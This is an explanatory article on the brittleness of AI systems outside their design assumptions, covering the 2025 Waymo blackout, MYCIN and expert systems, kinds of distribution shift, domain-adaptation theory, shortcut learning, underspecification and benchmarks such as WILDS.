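# Brittleness of data-driven AI systems outside their design assumptions, and its effect on the people who work with them

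## What brittleness is and where the idea comes from

In artificial intelligence and the engineering of decision aids, brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when a system meets a situation its design did not provide for. A brittle system can outperform a specialist on some of the cases its designers had in mind, yet fail badly on cases only slightly different, often with no outward sign that anything has changed. By the early 1980s researchers were using the word for programs built from hand-written rules. It applies equally to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. Both kinds depend on design assumptions about their inputs, surroundings, task or users, whether or not anyone wrote those assumptions down.

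For example, on 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly one-third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had already designed its driverless taxis there to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed, replies arrived late, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride and videos of several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service and sent the fleet back to its depots in waves.

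The confirmation step had worked in smaller outages. Waymo introduced it as a precaution early in the service, and it was sensible for one car at one junction. But it depended on requests arriving in manageable numbers, and they no longer did when a large part of the city lost power while a large fleet was on the road. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to a related assumption. Some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator's approach treats each vehicle as independent. The account of the backlog comes from Waymo and doesn't include how many cars waited or for how long.

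Brittleness differs from ordinary error. Every useful system makes mistakes on familiar cases, and a spam filter that loses one good message in two hundred is imperfect but not brittle. Its developers can measure that rate beforehand, and its users can plan around it. When a brittle system is used outside its design assumptions, the measured rate no longer applies, and the people relying on it may have no way to tell.

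Deliberate attack is harder to separate from brittleness, and not everyone separates them. Forbus, writing for the OECD, describes deep learning (the fitting of large neural networks) as brittle because inputs close to the training data often yield reasonable results, while inputs from outside it can yield arbitrarily wrong ones. His examples include altering a few pixels to change how a network classifies a scene, and adding small patches to a stop sign so that a network classifies it as a speed limit sign. The same weakness in the model may well cause both these failures and those that happen without an attacker. But an attacker searches for inputs that will fail, so the frequency of such failures depends on the attacker's skill and motives. How often a system meets a situation it wasn't designed for, such as a blackout, depends on conditions in the world and on what its designers provided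 for, so a developer who wants to know how a system will fare next winter has to ask about both.

### The word in expert systems

The first programs to be called brittle were expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge, usually as if-then rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called them brittle because they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers contemplated and "usually do not recognize their own limitations".

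McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. Yet if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN's rules linked facts about a patient to a treatment, but the program could not represent death or forecast what would happen to the patient during treatment.

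McCarthy also mentions that when a user entered a bacterium discovered after MYCIN was finished, the program returned "unrecognized response". This limitation is visible, and a doctor who sees the message knows to look elsewhere. The cholera case is worse because the program accepted every input and produced advice in the usual form.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, ranked brittleness on unforeseen problems as one of the two major limitations in building large software, along with the labour required. Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, described expert systems as operating on a high plateau of competence until they reach the edge of their knowledge and fall off steeply, an image that has lasted. They estimated that many useful tasks were narrow enough for 50 to 1,000 rules to bring a program to the level of a typical practitioner,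 so it could perform respectably without more general knowledge. As an example of how such a program fails, they imagined one for diagnosing skin disease that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and concludes that the car has measles.

Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that people also fail outside their expertise, but said that people are competent across a broader range of problems and that their performance declines more gradually beyond it. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with the same manufacturer's other products, and finally on switching the circuit off and on or hitting it. They favoured giving machines similar knowledge to fall back on. The CYC project set out to spend a decade building a very large store of everyday facts and rules of thumb, from which a program could reason when its specialist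 rules did not apply.

John Holland, best known for inventing genetic algorithms, tried to overcome brittleness through learning. His 1986 chapter "Escaping Brittleness" proposed general-purpose learning algorithms for systems made of many rules running in parallel. In the systems that followed this approach, one procedure adjusts each rule's strength according to how useful it is, and another creates new rules from old ones. Neural networks also seemed promising. Pomerleau thought existing camera-based steering systems coped with some conditions but not others partly because their processing stayed the same in every driving situation. His ALVINN, a small neural network of the late 1980s, was meant to control a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University more flexibly.

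Learning was supposed to make up for the designer's limited foresight. If the rules came from examples, nobody would have to think of every situation beforehand, and if the system went on adjusting, it would keep up with a changing world. Lenat and colleagues doubted this at the time. They listed machine learning among the "attractive, elegant answers" that had failed to scale up for want of a large base of real-world knowledge. They turned out to be wrong about scale, but the designer's foresight still matters. Someone still decides which examples to collect, and many models that learned from data run unchanged once in service, with processing as fixed as that of the systems Pomerleau wanted to replace.

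### Four causes, old and new

*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), a study of software for planning airline flights, identifies four causes of brittleness. A cooperative problem-solving system is a computer aid that works on a problem with a person, who makes the final decision. The designer may be unable to anticipate every scenario, or may knowingly oversimplify the model of the task because of cost, time or the limits of the technology. The designer may also wrongly predict how the system will behave in certain situations. Finally, the programmers may fail to implement the design as intended. All four causes also apply to systems that learn from data instead of following written rules, but they arise in different places.

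Developers of a learned system rarely list the situations it should handle. They rely on the data set to cover them, so the scenarios they anticipate depend on which population they sample and over what period. A model of shopping habits trained on data that end in 2019 omits the pandemic, without anyone having to decide to leave it out. Scenarios that are rare in the data cause much the same problem as missing ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that tropical cyclones fill only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. Even an enormous archive of weather therefore holds few of the worst cyclones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI weather model without the strongest cyclones and found that it could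 not forecast storms of Category 5, the top of the scale.

Designers of data-driven systems still simplify deliberately, but they do so when they choose the variables and define the label, the recorded quantity treated as the right answer in training. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may predict next year's bills instead, because it has billing records. This substitution does little harm as long as cost and illness go together, but it fails for patients who are very ill and get little treatment.

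Many AI weather models, for example, learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid, so a "correct" forecast is strictly one that agrees with ERA5. But Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds in cyclones. They found that two leading AI models still tended to forecast peak winds that were too weak, even after further training on data from a forecasting centre's operational system. They suspect that the earlier data still influences the models, though their comparison does not isolate the effect of the further training.

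Developers could not always foresee a system's behaviour even when they wrote its rules by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum warned that one can never be sure in advance how the knowledge already in a system will be used. Still, a patient engineer could read the rules. The developers of a learned system choose the data, the type of model and the measure of success, then have to test the model to find out how it behaves. It may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Developers can also misjudge the scope of the task. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights, and its rule for them evidently worked thousands of times that Saturday, but the rule dealt with a single car at a junction and the trouble arose across the fleet.

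Faulty implementation is the most ordinary of the four causes, and learning can hide it. If a clinic's scanner puts a faint bright band along the edge of every image, the model learns to work with banded images. It then scores well in tests at that clinic, but its accuracy may drop when the clinic buys a better scanner that doesn't add the band. Mislabelled records or a mistaken unit of measurement can also go unnoticed, because test data drawn from the same source contains the same errors.

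### Three kinds of distribution shift

For learned systems there is a more exact way to describe a changed situation. Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome to be predicted. A model estimates P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Its training cases follow some joint distribution P(x, y), and distribution shift means that the cases it meets in use follow a different one. The joint distribution can be factored in two ways:

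P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays put.

In the first, often called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome does not: P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a dealer fits a model of used-car prices to cars under ten years old, and a customer brings in a forty-year-old car. The market prices old cars as it did before, but the training data included none that old. If the model extends the downward slope of the first ten years, it will value a sought-after classic as scrap. The forty-year-old car is an out-of-distribution case, meaning that it is unlike the cases in the training data.

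In the second kind, label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change: P_train(y) ≠ P_use(y), while P(x|y) stays the same. Flu produces much the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer people have it. Say that fever with a cough occurs in 80% of patients with flu and in 10% of those without. If 30% of a clinic's patients have flu in winter, Bayes' rule gives a patient with both symptoms a probability of flu of

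0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77

If only 2% of patients have the disease in summer, the same calculation gives about 14%. A model trained on winter patients that still outputs 77% in July is badly wrong, even though the disease itself hasn't changed.

In the third kind, concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so P_train(y|x) ≠ P_use(y|x), even where the inputs look the same as before. When a shortage of new cars pushes buyers into the second-hand market, the same car with the same mileage sells for more than it did a year earlier. This is the hardest shift to monitor, because a check on the inputs alone can find nothing unusual, and the error appears only once actual sale prices arrive. The kinds of shift can overlap. The flu example also changes P(y|x), as the arithmetic shows, but only through the frequency of flu, and someone who knows the new frequency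 can correct for it.

A shift in the inputs does not guarantee failure. A record heatwave lies beyond anything in a weather model's training data, but the physics of the atmosphere stays the same, so the forecast depends on how much of that physics the model has captured. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reported that a conventional physics-based model did better than AI models on such records. The AI models did better under typical conditions, according to the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. The word "brittle" describes this pattern of strong performance under typical conditions and weaker performance outside them.

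By October the evidence was more mixed. Much of the earlier evidence concerned models that issue a single forecast, while newer models give probabilities for a range of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that these newer AI models missed far fewer episodes of record heat than the physics-based system did. Chalumeau and colleagues found that one AI model, FGN, gave better probabilistic forecasts of a cyclone's position than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but the peak winds it forecast were too weak. A description of such a model as brittle or robust should therefore specify what is being forecast.

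### The stated domain and the person in charge

Engineers try to keep a system away from situations it cannot handle by declaring its operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend it to operate. For a driverless car, these might include certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. The declaration can cover only the assumptions that somebody noticed. For example, a list of road conditions for a single car would not cover a thousand cars needing confirmation at the same time.

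Smith and colleagues call keeping a person "in the loop" the typical "safety valve" for brittleness. McCarthy relied on it when he judged that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided its user had some and understood the program's limits. He assumed the physician would know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to give it. He was judging joint performance, meaning how well the person and the machine do together. His assumption is plausible for cholera, which any doctor would recognise as dangerous, but it depends on the person's judgement staying independent of the machine's advice. In experiments with airline pilots and dispatchers, Smith and colleagues found that a recommendation shown early can change how people assess the situation, and that a poor recommendation can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

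## Theory: why fitting data gives no assurance beyond the data

The usual evidence for trusting a learned system is its score on a test, and statistical learning theory gives an exact account of what that score covers. Training starts from n cases (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a loss ℓ, a number that measures how bad each prediction is. The procedure then searches a family of models for a model f with a low average loss:

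(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average estimates R_P(f), the expected loss on the training distribution P. Developers usually also measure the loss on randomly selected cases kept out of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P.

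Held-out data from a distribution P give a good estimate of a model's error on P. If a model errs on 4% of 1,000 held-out cases, its true error rate on P very probably lies between about 3% and 5%. A larger held-out set narrows this range, but the range still applies only to P. When the cases the system handles in service follow a different distribution Q, its users care about its error rate on Q, R_Q(f). The developer can use data from P to estimate that rate only by assuming some relation between P and Q.

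*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A network is trained to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. It may have learned the difference between cats and dogs, or it may have learned a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it isn't. Both rules fit every training image and pass the held-out test, because the held-out images have the red pixel too. The rules give opposite answers on a photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow.

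The paper acknowledges that nobody expects a real network to fail in this way, but argues that the standard theorems of the 1980s can't explain why real networks wouldn't. Any explanation has to appeal to the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle in 1946 with the word "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally.

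### A missing variable: braking on ice

Less fanciful failures come from a variable that hardly moved while the developer was collecting data. A braking car travelling at speed v stops in a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction between tyre and road. Suppose a developer records speed and distance for thousands of stops on dry roads, where μ is about 0.7, and fits a model to them. The model will be close to d = 0.073v². At 20 m/s (72 km/h) it predicts about 29 m, which is correct. On ice, with μ at about 0.1, the car needs about 204 m, and the model still predicts 29.

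Another ten thousand dry stops would make the estimate of 0.073 more precise. But dry stops contain no information about the right figure for ice, which is 0.51. The model would score almost perfectly on a held-out test of dry stops.

Recording the friction is not enough either. If μ equals 0.7 in every training case, these three formulas fit the data equally well:

| Formula | Prediction at 20 m/s, dry road | Prediction at 20 m/s, ice |
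|---|---|---|
| d = 0.073v² (friction has no effect) | 29 m | 29 m |
| d = 0.051v²/μ (the physics) | 29 m | 204 m |
| d = 0.104v²μ (the effect reversed) | 29 m | 4 m |

Nor is it enough to add icy stops without recording friction. If 5% of the stops happened on ice, a model that minimises squared error would settle near the average for each speed, about 38 m at 20 m/s. That is too long for a dry road and dangerously short for ice. The developer needs both the variable and cases in which it varies. (In the terms of the previous section, ice is a concept shift for a model whose only input is speed, and a covariate shift for a model that also takes friction as an input.)

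### The error bound and the term nobody can measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting can be expected to do well in another. They call the setting with labelled training data the source and the setting of use the target. For every classifier h in a family H, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

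apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow. Here ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate in the target and ε_S(h) its error rate in the source. Training pushes the source error down, and a held-out test estimates it.

The divergence d(S, T) compares the inputs in the two settings. Any two classifiers from H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it depends only on disagreements between classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues approximated a related quantity by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better such a classifier does, the further apart the two settings are.

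The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any one classifier in H can reach across both settings:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains this minimum. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½·d(S, T). Their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

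To estimate λ, a developer would need the target error of h*, which requires correct labels for a sample of target cases. As Ben-David and colleagues remark, anyone with enough labelled target data to do this would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their experiments on Amazon reviews of different kinds of product, they treated λ as negligible because a single good classifier for all products probably exists, since people use similar words to praise different products. That seems right, but it relies on knowledge of how people write reviews.

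The braking example shows that λ can be large even when the source error and the divergence, the two quantities the developer can check, are both zero. Suppose a classifier must predict from speed alone whether the car will stop within 50 m, and speeds range from 10 to 25 m/s on both dry roads and ice. The car always stops within that distance on the dry road and never does on ice. A classifier that always answers yes therefore has a source error of zero but is wrong every time on ice. The divergence is also zero because the speeds follow the same distribution in both settings. Any classifier that uses only speed gets the same share of cases wrong on ice as it gets right on the dry road, so λ is 1.

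*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) replaces the ordinary training-error target with a requirement that the classifier disagree with each candidate rule on the new inputs no more often than that rule erred on the training data. This tightens the bound by removing the source-error term. What remains is roughly divergence plus λ, and λ is unavoidable in the worst case.

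His paper belongs to work on testable learning, in which the algorithm may return no classifier if it cannot certify that the training carries over. This protects against brittleness under some shifts. But the certificate is relative to λ, and the definition requires the algorithm to accept whenever the inputs in training and use have the same distribution. The inputs in the braking example do, so the algorithm would accept, and a classifier that was always wrong would satisfy the guarantee.

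Aaronson and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that bounds of this type are too pessimistic to be useful. Changing one pixel can raise the divergence to its maximum even when any sensible classifier would still work on the new data. The bound was also too pessimistic in the Amazon experiments. With books or DVDs as the source and clothing as the target, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than chance. Ben-David and colleagues still found the approximation of some use for comparing sources, since more distant sources did lead to more errors, but they did not offer its values as predictions of the error.

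Aaronson and colleagues replace overall similarity with a condition on the features that matter. Suppose the true rule and the learned rule each depend on at most k of the n available features. Then with roughly (d + k·log n)/ε training cases, where d measures how flexible the family of rules is, every learned rule that fits them all will very probably have an error of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and on any other that matches it on the features the two rules use, however much the other features change. A rule that depends only on the animal's shape therefore carries over to photographs with yellow pixels, but the theorem doesn't cover the rule that also uses the pixel, since the pixel has changed.

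It doesn't cover the car on ice either, because the true rule for braking uses friction. A developer can inspect which features the learned rule uses, at least in a simple model. But to identify the features the true rule uses, someone needs knowledge of the world that the training set may not contain.

### Reweighting the cases

If a developer has inputs from the new setting but no outcomes, one remedy is to reweight the training cases. Each case x gets the weight

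w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q(x) is how common such a case is in use and p(x) how common it was in training. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, and every kind of case found in use also occurs in training, the weighted average loss on the training data estimates the loss in use. Say friction is on record, 90% of the training stops were on dry roads and 10% on wet ones, and winter driving is half and half. Each dry stop then counts as 0.56 of a case and each wet stop as 5.

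For ice, p(x) is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The data contain no icy stops to weight, and reweighting the dry and wet stops cannot make up for that. Weighting is not much more reliable when icy stops are merely scarce. If 5 of 1,000 recorded stops are icy, and a fifth of winter journeys are on ice, each icy stop gets a weight of 40. A fifth of the total weight then rests on five measurements, one of which may be a misreading.

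The same ratio appears in theory about language models. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It bounds the error on a new distribution of tasks by the error on the training distribution multiplied by the largest value of the ratio. If that value is 40, a 1% error on the training distribution guarantees only that the error in use stays below 40%. Giving unusual tasks more weight in training keeps the ratio smaller, but the paper finds that this worsens performance on ordinary tasks.

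Reweighting can do harm even when the training data contains the relevant cases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that some pairs of problems look identical in the data available for training, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other. Stavropoulos notes that choosing weights to make the training inputs resemble the new ones can also raise λ by any amount. Because λ cannot be observed, the developer would get no warning.

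The same impossibility paper examines three common assumptions: that the inputs in the two settings are similar, that some classifier in the family does well in both, and that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee that any algorithm will succeed without labelled target cases. The assumption of an unchanged relation, which justifies reweighting, is rather weak by itself.

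Collecting more inputs from the new setting sometimes helps, but the number needed can be enormous. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the required number of examples can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the training setting and the new one are related. They also describe conditions under which most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to obtain.

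### What training does with a shortcut

A model can fail because cases are missing from its training data, but it can also fail because a shortcut predicts better in that data than the right information does. Suppose a classifier has two features for deciding between two equally common outcomes. The stable feature points to the right answer 80% of the time, both in training and in use. The shortcut does so 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in use, which is no better than chance.

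If the classifier may use only one feature, training selects the shortcut because its error rate is 5%, compared with 20% for the stable feature. The score of 95% on the held-out test confirms the choice. In use, the score falls to 50%, whereas the stable feature would have kept it at 80%.

Allowing both features makes no difference to the answers. Suppose the two features make their mistakes independently. The best way to combine them is to give each a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right. For the stable feature that is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and for the shortcut ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The shortcut outweighs the stable feature whenever they disagree, so the classifier gives exactly the answers that the shortcut alone would give. The stable feature affects only the stated confidence:

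| | Stated probability of being right | Actual frequency in training | Actual frequency in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features agree | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| The features disagree | 83% | 83% | 20% |

So the stated probabilities are correct on the training distribution but badly wrong in use. When the features disagree, doing the opposite of what the classifier recommends would be right four times out of five, but nothing in the training data or the held-out test would give anyone a reason to do so.

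D'Amour and colleagues describe a study by Winkler and colleagues (2019) of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous, and their judgement may have used information that wasn't in the photograph. The most accurate possible classifier for data like this has to use the ink. But a clinic that wants the network's help with a diagnosis would usually photograph the lesion before anyone had marked it. The training procedure has worked correctly in cases like this, and a better optimiser or a larger sample from the same clinics would strengthen the reliance on ink.

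### Many models with the same score

Sometimes a model that does well in both settings scores as highly as any other, but the training procedure may still return a different one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with about equally good held-out scores. The three braking formulas are a simple example. In a real system, the choice between them might depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the model's starting point.

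D'Amour and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a textbook model of an epidemic. An infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference. For instance, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 a day, but the first pair leads to a peak with about 15% of the population infected and the second to a peak of about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure. The simulated epidemic followed the model exactly, so neither wrong equations nor noisy data caused the differences.

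To look for the same effect in larger systems, they then trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The fifty copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. The effect depended on the type of change, and for altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

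A larger model first trained on 300 million images also showed the pattern. This is some evidence that scale does not remove it, though both models are small by later standards. In another experiment, ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The comparison used only 287 images from that type of camera.

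Linear models are affected too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different, equally defensible selection from the near-duplicates. The models did about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied far more on subjects whom the study classed as non-British, and how a model ranked on one group was only weakly related to how it ranked on the other (rank correlation 0.135).

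When the best-scoring model depends on a shortcut, as in the ink example, choosing among the best-scoring models does not help. With underspecification, some of the candidates may be sound, and a test under altered conditions can identify them, but someone has to think of those conditions. A developer who tested the fifty image classifiers only for brightness would have found little difference between them.

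### The causal reply and where it fails

If training on pooled data rewards shortcuts, one response is to keep the data from each source separate. Suppose the data come from two hospitals. The stable feature is right 80% of the time in both, while the shortcut is right 95% of the time in the first and 85% in the second. Training on the pooled data still favors the shortcut, because it is right 90% of the time on average. Comparing the two hospitals shows that the shortcut's accuracy varies from place to place.

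Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds on this idea. It assumes that the data come from several known environments and that the mechanism producing the outcome from its direct causes is the same in all of them, whatever else changes. Relationships that hold in every known environment may then also hold in a new one. The friction formula is such a relationship because it holds on every road surface, whereas the link between speed alone and stopping distance does not.

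Image data does not list the causes as separate variables, so Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a version for learned features, called invariant risk minimisation. It searches for a representation Φ of the inputs, and a classifier w that uses it, with the lowest average error for which w is also the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment. In the example, the best weight on the shortcut is 2.94 at the first hospital and 1.73 at the second, so a classifier that takes both features as they stand cannot be best at both hospitals. With the stable feature alone, the best weight is 1.39 everywhere, which satisfies the constraint. Using only that feature lowers accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the data from 90% to 80%.

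Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the method succeeds. In their mathematical model, each case has some features whose relation to the label is fixed and others whose relation to it varies between environments. If the observed inputs are a linear function of these features, then even with unlimited data from each environment, the method finds the right classifier only when there are more training environments than varying features. With 50 features that vary from hospital to hospital, it would need at least 51 hospitals. With fewer, some classifier that uses varying features satisfies the method's constraint and has a lower error than the right one, so the method picks the wrong classifier even when it works as intended.

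The non-linear case, which is closer to images and text, is worse. For the practical form of the method, which replaces the strict constraint with a penalty, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that agrees with the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and incurs almost no penalty. On environments sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained classifier, and if the shortcut's correlation reverses there, it can be wrong nearly every time. With such a classifier, the method helps only when the new environment resembles the training ones, and ordinary training would have done reasonably well there anyway. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but not how often training would produce one.

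Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical linear form of invariant risk minimization can miss the natural invariance even in much simpler problems that closely follow the method's motivating examples. On these problems, it can also do worse in new environments than ordinary training. They also found the method extremely fragile when the sample is finite.

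These results count against particular methods. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue more generally that a system needs causal knowledge to be robust. They proved that an agent whose decisions stay close to the best available across a large enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. A braking aid that gave good advice on dry, wet and icy roads would have to encode, in some form, how friction affects stopping distance. The theorem assumes an agent that is already robust, so it doesn't show how to train one, and good performance on a single distribution isn't enough for it to apply.

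### Worst cases and actual frequencies

None of these theorems predicts how often a deployed system will fail. The error bound is a ceiling, and the true error may be far lower. The impossibility results show that bad cases exist for any algorithm, but not how common they are. The theory also allows for success on unfamiliar inputs, such as the AI forecasts of record heat mentioned earlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the aim as making the necessary assumptions explicit. It adds that training on many sources often improves transfer, though the conditions of use will still differ from the training mixture.

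Estimating how often the system will fail also requires knowing the share of cases in use, s, that come from changed conditions. In the shortcut example, the classifier's overall accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45s, against a constant 0.80 for the stable feature. The shortcut is therefore more accurate on average as long as s is below one third. A hospital where s is 10% would measure an accuracy of 90.5%, and its managers might reasonably be pleased with the system. But more than half of the errors would occur in the 10% of cases that come from changed conditions, where the classifier would be right only half the time.

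## Tests of models alone under changed conditions

A direct way to measure what a model loses outside its training distribution is to train it on cases from one source and score it on cases from another. The sources might be hospitals, cameras, countries or years. Suppose a tumour detector scores 90% on new slides from the hospital that supplied its training data and 70% on slides from a second hospital. It has lost 20 points, but the shift may not account for all of them, because the second hospital's slides could simply be harder to read. A native model, trained on the second hospital's own slides, gives an idea of how hard they are. If it scores 75% there, the loss divides into two parts:

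90 − 70 = (90 − 75) + (75 − 70)

Fifteen points then reflect harder slides, and only five reflect the shift.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and tested it on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to detect, so a low score in a new region can exaggerate the harm done by the shift. A comparison model trained only on North American fields would have needed about as many labelled images as the original had from Europe. Koh and colleagues did not have that many, so they trained the comparison model on a mixture of images from both regions. It scored 63.3% on the North American fields, against 49.6% for the model trained only on European ones, so the shift itself lowered the score by about 14 points.

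### A second ImageNet and two collections of shifts

Accuracy can fall even when new test data is collected to match the original closely. ImageNet is a large set of labelled web photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new test photographs. They used the same image-hosting site and similar upload dates, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

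An obvious suspicion was that a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the particular images in the old test set. The most recent models should then have lost the most, since they came at the end of all that tuning. But Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of the models hardly changed, and that on ImageNet the two accuracies followed a simple formula:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

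Each point gained on the old photographs brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. The drop was also too large to be due to chance, because a sample of 10,000 fixes the accuracy to within about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder, and when they kept only the easiest candidates, the scores returned almost to their original level. Ten thousand photographs are too few to train a comparable model, so nobody knows how well a model trained on the new photographs would have done. Still, small choices about which images to keep had lowered the models' accuracy by about ten points, and few developers would have thought to list those choices as design assumptions.

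WILDS brings together ten data sets in which the shift arises from ordinary use. These are some of its results for models trained in the standard way:

| Task | What changes | Comparison score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Completing lines of code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
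| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |

Only the satellite row uses a comparison model trained partly on the changed conditions. The tumour row compares one model's scores in two places, so some of its 23-point gap may come from a difference in difficulty between them.

Koh and colleagues also tried training methods meant to make models more robust. Invariant risk minimisation, whose theoretical weaknesses the previous section described, scored 15.1 on identifying animals from new wildlife cameras, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training. A method that focuses training on whichever group has the highest loss raised the worst group's accuracy in detecting toxic comments from 56% to 70%, but did no better than ordinary training on any of the other nine tasks.

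Koh and colleagues included a data set only if the shift caused a large drop in performance, so these gaps do not show how much performance models typically lose. They list several data sets that they left out because the drop was not large, including ones for object recognition for driving in different locations and for the sentiment of reviews across product categories.

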